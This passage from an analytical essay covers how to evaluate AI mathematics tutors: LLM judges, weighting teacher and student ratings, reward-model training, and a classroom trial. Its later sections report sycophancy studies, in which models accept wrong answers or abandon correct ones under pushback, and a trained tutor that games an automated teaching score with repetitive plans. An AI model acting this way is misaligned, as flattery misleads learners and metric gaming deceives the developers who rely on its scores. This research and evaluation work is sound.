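The closest test is *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026). It used 4,478 evaluations by 321 Japanese high-school students of AI feedback on their own biology answers. The feedback came in six styles, including one with extra praise, and students rated it on six criteria, such as clarity, using a three-point scale. The researchers checked whether average scores from six models ranked the 36 combinations of style and criterion in the same order as the students' average scores.

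Without any information about the students, the rank correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.64, and GPT-5's was the highest. Adding students' personality traits raised the correlation for Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0.43 to 0.71 but lowered it for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.53 to 0.10. The models' average error fell in all six cases, so the traits brought the scores closer to the students' general level. They did not reliably improve the ranking, which is mostly what a developer choosing between tutors needs.

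Even a correlation of 0.64 is imprecise when it is based on only 36 averages. Its 95% range is roughly 0.4 to 0.8. It may also overstate how well a model predicts students' preferences. If students score every style higher for clarity than for another criterion, a model can achieve a good correlation by predicting only that difference.

Individual students' ratings were harder to predict, with correlations often around 0.1 when the models saw no examples. Showing the models six of a student's other evaluations improved every result, and the highest correlation reached 0.48. Part of that improvement may come from learning that a particular student gives everything high scores. The models also overrated very detailed feedback full of symbols, which is a worrying error in a judge of mathematics tutors.

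Occhipinti and colleagues tested role instructions on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, which are closer to respect. They gave 23 models descriptions of raters by gender, age, race and education, then compared the predicted ratings with those of real people in each group. The descriptions moved predictions towards majority groups' ratings and away from minority groups', most strongly for offensiveness. The study had no student or teacher groups, and its youngest raters were 18.

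Ratings of one Reddit comment show how giving a model a role can produce a caricature. Of four women who rated the comment, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When prompted to answer as a woman, Llama 70B assigned a probability of 84% to "not offensive at all". A judge told to answer as a student could similarly predict one typical reaction and miss the few students whom a reply would humiliate.

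### The case for automated judges

Automated judges are cheap and can score far more text than people can. The tutoring benchmark involved about 74,000 conversations in its main condition alone, too many to hire teachers to label every turn. A judge can also screen replies before any child sees them, which is useful when children are hard to recruit. Handa's team, for example, couldn't survey anyone under 13.

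Automated judges can also match experts well. On the relevance of news summaries, the two judges agreed with the median of three experts at 0.47 and 0.51, while each expert agreed with the median of the other two at 0.42 on average. A three-person median is a slightly easier target, but the judges were at least close to expert level. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that models agreed with experts much better than crowd workers did, provided that the experts agreed with one another. The experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviour.

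Automated judges match people's ratings less closely on subjective qualities. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), agreement between a judge and people was 0.63 on whether an answer expressed the right value, but 0.32 on whether its tone and reasoning seemed authentic. An automated judge is therefore a more reasonable substitute for a teacher checking whether a reply identifies the mistake than for a student reporting how the reply feels.

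Developers can still use a judge to supplement a small number of student ratings. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combines a judge's useful but biased scores with human ratings to correct the bias. In a simple version, the judge scores every reply and students rate a random sample from each tutor. Suppose the judge's average scores for respect are 4.6 for tutor X and 4.4 for tutor Y, but in the samples students score X's replies 0.5 lower than the judge does and Y's only 0.1 lower. The corrected averages are 4.1 and 4.3, which puts Y ahead. Each tutor needs its own correction, because a shared one would leave X ahead.

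### What to test before a judge replaces students

The automated judge's ratings need to be checked against ratings from students of the right age, using replies from the tutors being compared, with separate results for warmth, respect and expected embarrassment.

Testing whether a judge agrees with students better than one student does is not enough, because a judge that reproduces teachers' views instead can pass. Suppose 20 students rate each reply, with the single-student reliability of 0.15 used earlier. One student's ratings would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 19. If students' and teachers' underlying views correlate at 0.64, a judge that perfectly copied teachers' views would correlate at about 0.56 with the students' average. A judge that perfectly captured the students' shared view would reach 0.88, which is a better target than 0.34.

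Replies that students and teachers rank differently are the most informative about whose ratings a judge reproduces. One set of raters should identify these replies and another should provide the scores for the check, to avoid the selection effect that He's team found. If the judge's ratings match the teachers' on most of these replies, it can't substitute for students, even if its overall correlation is high.

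Developers should also check whether the judge predicts how many students would feel embarrassed, as well as the average student rating. They could add praise to a tutor's reply to a wrong answer, or make the tutor answer its own question, and see whether the judge's ratings change in the same way as students' ratings. They would need to repeat these checks for each new judge, prompt or tutor.

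## Choosing between models when the groups disagree

If a school has collected careful ratings and its students still prefer one model while its teachers prefer the other, it has to decide what it wants to measure before choosing. Students' ratings for respect can show how a reply feels to the people who would receive it, and teachers' ratings of the explanation can show whether it is sound teaching. Neither rating measures whether students learn more, so to find that out the school would need to test them on problems they haven't seen before.

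These three questions can have different answers. Students might enjoy a tutor that gives away every solution but learn very little from it, or learn a lot from one that keeps asking good questions but lose patience with it. If a school asks students and teachers for one overall rating and averages the results, it can't tell whether a low score means the reply was cold, wrong or tiresome.

### Who should decide what

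Students are the best judges of whether a reply feels respectful or shaming because the feelings are theirs, even if most student raters only imagine receiving it. But teachers are better placed to know whether a student will be glad by the end of term of a correction that hurts today.

Students' ratings are a much poorer guide to accuracy, because people can find a misleading chatbot helpful. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. People rated it as more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the theory. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes research in which people trusted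 a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

Teachers should therefore have the final say on accuracy, at least in subjects they know well. They are less reliable judges of teaching method, because they disagree about it and some of their beliefs could bias their ratings. In *A values-aligned intervention fosters growth mindset–supportive teaching and reduces inequality*, Hecht, Bryan and Yeager (2023) surveyed 965 American mathematics teachers. Those who thought that growth-mindset support lowers academic standards were more sceptical about using it (β = 0.38), and the link was stronger in schools serving poorer students. A teacher with this belief might give a supportive reply a low score for teaching quality even if it asks a lot of the student.

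A reasonable starting point is to let students decide questions of respect and expected embarrassment, and teachers decide questions of accuracy and method. Each group's opinion on the other's questions is still useful as a warning. For example, if teachers find a reply humiliating but the student raters don't, the teachers may be thinking of younger or less confident children.

### Five rules and two winners

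Sometimes a school will want to count both groups' ratings of the same quality. Suppose 20 teachers and 100 students rate two replies for respect on a scale from 1 to 6. Teachers give reply A an average of 5.2 and reply B 4.6, while students give A 4.3 and B 4.8. These numbers are invented, and they could also be two models' averages over many replies.

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
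| Teachers only | 5.20 | 4.60 | A |
| Students only | 4.30 | 4.80 | B |
| Mean of the two group averages | 4.75 | 4.70 | A |
| Mean of all 120 raters | 4.45 | 4.77 | B |
| Lower of the two group averages | 4.30 | 4.60 | B |

Using only one group's ratings assumes that the other group has nothing to add about the quality being rated. This assumption is easier to defend for a narrow question, such as whether a reply would embarrass the student, than for an overall rating.

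The mean of the two group averages gives teachers and students equal weight, however many of each took part. Equal weight sounds neutral, but it is as much a choice as any other. With a weight of *w* for students and 1 − *w* for teachers, the combined scores are

A = 5.2 − 0.9w

B = 4.6 + 0.2w.

A and B score equally when the students' weight, *w*, is about 0.55. A wins below that weight and B wins above it, so two people with the same data would choose different replies if one gave students a weight of 60% and the other gave them 50%.

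The equal-weight mean also assumes that a point means the same to both groups. A wins here because the teachers' gap of 0.6 is larger than the students' gap of 0.5. If teachers generally spread their scores 25% more widely than students do, rescaling their scores to match the students' spread would shrink the teachers' gap to 0.48, and B would win.

If all the raters are pooled, each group's weight depends on how many of its members were recruited. Students make up 83% of the raters in this example, so they get 83% of the weight. If the school had found 84 teachers instead of 20 and their averages had stayed the same, A would have won. Pooling makes sense when the raters are a random sample of one population whose members should all count equally, but students and teachers are seldom recruited that way.

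Choosing the reply with the higher minimum protects whichever group likes a reply least. Strong enthusiasm from teachers can't make up for students feeling disrespected, or the reverse. But this is the only one of the five rules that compares a student average directly with a teacher average, so the result can change if one group tends to give higher scores. Suppose teachers score everything 0.4 higher than students do for reasons unrelated to the replies. After subtracting 0.4 from the teachers' averages, B's lower score is 4.2 and A's is still 4.3, so A wins. The subtraction doesn't change the winner under the other four rules.

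Some of these results are also very uncertain. Suppose everyone rated both replies, and the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 in each group. The students' preference for B is then 0.5 points, with a 95% range of about 0.2 to 0.8. The teachers' preference for A is larger, at 0.6, but with only 20 teachers the range is wider, from about −0.1 to 1.3. A's lead of 0.05 on the equal-weight mean has a range of about −0.3 to 0.4, so it is practically a tie. A school that wants to use this rule should recruit more teachers before debating the weights.

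### Minimum scores and separate results

A school can also treat some faults as disqualifying. It might require an average respect rating of at least 4.5 from each group, then choose among the remaining models by teaching quality or cost. B would pass, and A would fail because its average from students is 4.3. With a minimum of 4.7, neither would pass, and the school would have to find a third model or lower the minimum.

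Minimums work particularly well for accuracy. If a reply teaches a child to add denominators when adding fractions, a kind tone shouldn't make up for the points it loses.

A minimum average rating can still fail to protect some students. B's average of 4.8 could come from 90 students who average about 5.2 and 10 who give it a 1. The school could therefore also limit the share of students who disagree that the tutor would treat them with respect.

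The choice of cut-off matters a lot when scores are close to it. In Handa's study, the teachers' and students' shame ratings for the expert rewordings fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. Chance can also move an average across the cut-off. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the teachers' average of 4.6 for B has a 95% range of about 4.0 to 5.2. The school would need more than 550 teachers to be confident that a true average of 4.6 was above 4.5. It should at least choose the cut-off before seeing any scores, so that nobody can move it to keep a model they prefer.

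Whichever rule the school uses, it should publish the two groups' results separately so that another school can apply different weights or minimums. Readers can't recover the two results from a combined score of 4.75, which could describe a reply that both groups like or one that divides them.

### Keeping the disagreement during training

Developers can use ratings to train a model as well as to choose one. They commonly train a *reward model*, a program that predicts which replies people prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher predicted scores. If the reward model is trained on everyone's choices together, the group that supplied the most choices has the most influence, much as it does in a pooled mean.

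Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed an alternative called *jury learning* in 2022. Their system learns to predict how each individual rater would judge a new item. The developer then chooses the members of an imaginary jury and combines their predicted judgments. For replies A and B, averaging the scores of six students and six teachers would favor A, but replacing one teacher with a student would change the choice to B. The developer still has to choose how to weight the groups, but must do so explicitly.

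In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed predicting a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. Suppose every student gives one reply a 4, while half give another reply a 6 and half give it a 2. Both average 4, so a reward model that predicts only the average can't distinguish them. With the full distribution, a developer could tell them apart and avoid replies that some students would hate.

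Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues applied the minimum rule to training in 2024. Their method learns a separate reward model for each group of people with similar preferences, then trains the language model to raise the score of the group that is worst off. In symbols, it looks for the model that maximises

min(students' average score, teachers' average score).

Training can find a better compromise than a choice between two finished replies. A model that wrote replies like A 18% of the time and replies like B the rest of the time would average about 4.71 with both groups, which is higher than B's minimum of 4.6. Ideally, the model would learn to write a third kind of reply that both groups liked. But if teachers are just more generous with their scores, the method will give too much weight to students' preferences.

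Researchers first tested all three methods on models far weaker than today's. The methods also depend on good predictions of what students would think, and those predictions need the same checks as any other automated judgments.

### Whether ratings predict behaviour

A school might care about respect for its own sake, but it probably also hopes a respectful tutor will keep students working. Handa and colleagues write that students' judgments of hypothetical teachers correlate with real teachers' behaviour and students' learning. They cite *Efficiently Exploring the Causal Role of Contextual Moderators in Behavioral Science* (Hecht, Dweck and colleagues, 2022), which reports the experiments behind their survey questions.

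Those four experiments, with 3,235 participants, don't support such a strong claim on their own. The teachers were invented, so there was no real behaviour to compare the answers with. The researchers measured students' choices between easier and harder work, and relied on earlier evidence linking such choices to achievement.

The experiments did find that a teacher's approach affects whether students act on their beliefs. According to *Shifting the mindset culture to address global educational disparities*, students who believed more strongly that ability can grow were more willing to choose challenging work if their teacher was supportive, but not if the teacher treated ability as fixed. The effects were strongest when the teacher offered both encouraging messages and real opportunities, such as credit for improvement.

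A tutor's encouragement, such as "I think you can get it", may do little if the program then moves on without letting the student try again. Raters who see one reply at a time can't judge whether the tutor gives the student that chance.

*How Can We Inspire Nations of Learners?* (Rege, Hanselman and colleagues, 2021) offered a national sample of American ninth graders (about 14 to 15 years old) a hypothetical choice of extra-credit work similar to the one in Handa's study. Among the 7,215 who had not received growth-mindset training, 37% chose the hard assignment. In Handa's study, the share was also 37% after GPT-4's self-critiqued replies, but only 20% after the originals.

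The two samples and surveys differ, so the match could be a coincidence. But it suggests that the unsupportive originals may have put students off hard work, and that the best rewordings only avoided this. That would still be useful, but less so than making students keener on hard work than usual.

Rege and colleagues also report that a different measure, in which students make a mathematics worksheet, predicts later outcomes. This is encouraging for research on students' willingness to take on challenges, but it doesn't validate the single hypothetical question that Handa's team used.

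Better evidence that respect and learning can improve together comes from a Texas trial. Researchers randomly assigned mathematics teachers to training on either the science of learning or how to respond to mistakes and show belief in their students. According to *Supplemental Online Materials for A Scalable, Theory-Based Intervention* (2025), students whose teachers received the training on mistakes and belief rated those teachers higher for respect and scored higher in mathematics. The gain in mathematics was twice as large for students whose teachers started with a stronger belief that ability is fixed. But the training also encouraged teachers to let students correct their mistakes for credit, so students may have learned more from the second chances than from feeling respected.

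An earlier trial by Hecht, Bryan and Yeager compared 155 teachers who took a 45-minute online course on growth-mindset support with 164 who took a different course. The growth-mindset course raised pass rates by four percentage points overall, and by 6 to 11 points in classes with more students from poorer families, according to *Shifting the mindset culture to address global educational disparities*.

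Both trials changed how teachers behaved for months, but a school can't use either one to estimate how much more students would learn from a tutor whose replies score half a point higher for respect.

### A classroom trial of an AI tutor

The most direct way to answer that question is to assign students to tutors at random and test them afterwards. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a study close to this, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When students got a question wrong on Eedi's mathematics platform, they received either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A person checked each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it.

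| Result after a mistake | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Misunderstanding eventually resolved | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic correct | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat hints on the first two measures. The third is the best test of learning because students answered the question without help. On that measure, LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% range from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better, which is promising, but there may be no difference.

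The trial also shows that a small survey gives a school little information about learning. On average, students who had a tutor rated the support 3.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.6 for those who received hints. Only 27 students responded, and the ranges around the two averages overlap heavily, so the survey barely distinguished two kinds of help whose results differed by about 26 percentage points on the second attempt.

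Nobody asked the students about respect or embarrassment, but the tutors' edits suggest where teaching quality and students' feelings might diverge. The tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's messages unchanged. Of the edits they made, 44.3% adjusted the pace, often because the model kept asking questions after the student had had enough. One tutor described the typical student's reaction as "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

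A teacher who saw any one of those questions alone might have scored it highly, even if the student would have given a low score to the fifth in a row. Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone or persona. One tutor thought the model's emojis seemed fake and that students noticed.

People checked every message, so the trial can't show how the model would have done without them. It also compared one AI tutor with human tutors, not with another AI tutor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5.5-point difference between two models on the next-topic question, a school would need about 1,200 answers per model, and more if the same students answered several times. Few schools could collect that many answers alone, but a company with many users could.

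### Whether students reward flattery

If students have more influence, a tutor might earn high ratings by praising or agreeing with wrong answers. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) provides the best-known evidence. The researchers rewrote real chatbot replies to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. People confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. The researchers then compared each model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

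On plain questions, warmth training raised the share of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for plain questions.

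To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct rewrites of the same replies. Those models' error rates changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall. Differences in reply length also explained little of the effect.

Students being tutored often state a wrong answer and are sometimes upset about it, and these are the conditions in which the warm models did worst. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a standard test of school mathematics problems, so the main danger in using one as a mathematics tutor may be that it can solve the problem but doesn't tell the student that their answer is wrong.

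Ibrahim's team trained the models on warm text, not on anyone's ratings, and no students took part, so the experiment doesn't show that students' ratings reward flattery. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 70B, are also old. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that warmth itself is to blame. It compares a prompt that asks for warmth everywhere with prompts that adapt the tone to the situation, and tries to separate the effects of warmth from those of training a model on unfamiliar text. On this view, developers should ask "when warmth is appropriate and when it interferes with the task".

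Newer research suggests that models can give in to users even without being trained to sound warm. In a UNESCO-backed study described in IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026), all 15 models abandoned correct answers about the climate after users challenged them. A school should therefore test every AI tutor for sycophancy, including the ones that sound cold.

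Student ratings that are good enough for choosing between models may be dangerous for training one. A school that uses them to pick the better of two finished tutors can only reward flattery that is already there, but a developer who trains a model on them for thousands of steps gives it many chances to develop new ways of pleasing students.

None of this justifies replacing students' ratings for respect with teachers'. But a student who finds a reply respectful can still be wrong about whether it is true, so the school should check the truth separately. It could give both models the same set of wrong answers, such as "I think 3/4 + 1/2 is 4/6", with and without "I feel so stupid today" added. Teachers could then count how often each model fails to correct the mistake, and the school could reject any model that fails too often. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling the chatbot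 to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. A similar instruction might help a tutor, but the school would need to test it.

### Whether models can game teaching scores

Measures of teaching quality can go wrong in the same way. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) introduced a score for how well a tutor adapts its teaching to a student. The tutor read a short description of a learner and planned five activities. For each activity, it made five choices, such as how much support to give, each from four options. Each choice received a score from −1 to +1, based on tables drawn from theories of learning, and the plan's score was the average of all 25.

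The researchers trained a model to improve the lowest-scoring plans. The average score on the 30 weakest cases rose from +0.05 to +0.42. But 31 trained educators, who didn't know which plans had changed, lowered their average rating from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

Most of what went wrong came from how the score was calculated. The calculation scored each activity separately and assumed that the learner never changed. If repeated practice was the best choice for the first activity, it was also the best for the other four, so a plan that repeated the same choices five times got the highest possible score. The trained model produced such a plan in every case. For one of the five kinds of choice, it gave 200 different learners the same option. Its score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the average didn't show the loss because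 scores for the other four rose.

Educators noticed the repetition. The changed plans they criticized as monotonous had an average rating of 2.2, compared with 3.2 for the other changed plans. The trained model also wrote generic descriptions that hardly mentioned the learner, so its choices may not explain the whole drop in ratings.

This partly favours teachers, who caught a fault that had raised the automated score. But their ratings of the original plans were less impressive. About 90% were a 4 or a 5, agreement between educators was close to zero, and the plans with the lowest automated scores got about the same ratings as those with the highest. Either the score was wrong about those plans or the educators couldn't see the differences. No learners followed the plans, so we can't tell which.

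If teachers give nearly every tidy plan a 4 or a 5, a developer could probably train a model to please them without improving its teaching. Rating one reply at a time would make this easier. "I appreciate your effort" may deserve a high score once, but a student or teacher who sees only one reply can't tell that the tutor opens every message that way. Both groups should therefore rate whole conversations as well as single replies. Developers who train on ratings should also reserve some raters and some tests of learning for checking the trained model.

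### A reporting checklist

Anyone who publishes a comparison of models should report enough for a reader with different priorities to reach a different decision. That means including:

- **The questions.** Give the exact wording for each group, the scale and any reversed items. State whether each score is about how the reply feels, how well it teaches or how much students learn.
- **The raters.** Give the number in each group, the students' ages and the teachers' subjects. State whether students received the replies or imagined receiving them, and what everyone knew about the author.
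- **Separate results.** Report each group's average and its uncertainty for every model and every quality, before any combined score.
- **The spread.** Report how many students expected to feel embarrassed or disrespected, including results for younger students and any other group likely to react differently.
- **The disagreement.** Report how often the groups preferred different replies, and how much of that could be noise.
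- **The rule.** State the weights and minimum scores, whether the team chose them before seeing the results, and which model would win under other rules. For replies A and B, the report would say that B wins if students have more than about 55% of the weight.
- **Accuracy.** Report mistakes separately, including how often each model accepts a student's wrong answer.
- **Training.** State whether the developer trained the model on these ratings or similar ones, and give results from raters who played no part in the training.
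- **Learning.** Report how students did later without help. If nobody tested this, say so next to the ratings.
- **The version.** Give the model's exact version, its instructions and the test dates, because an update can change its tone without changing its name.
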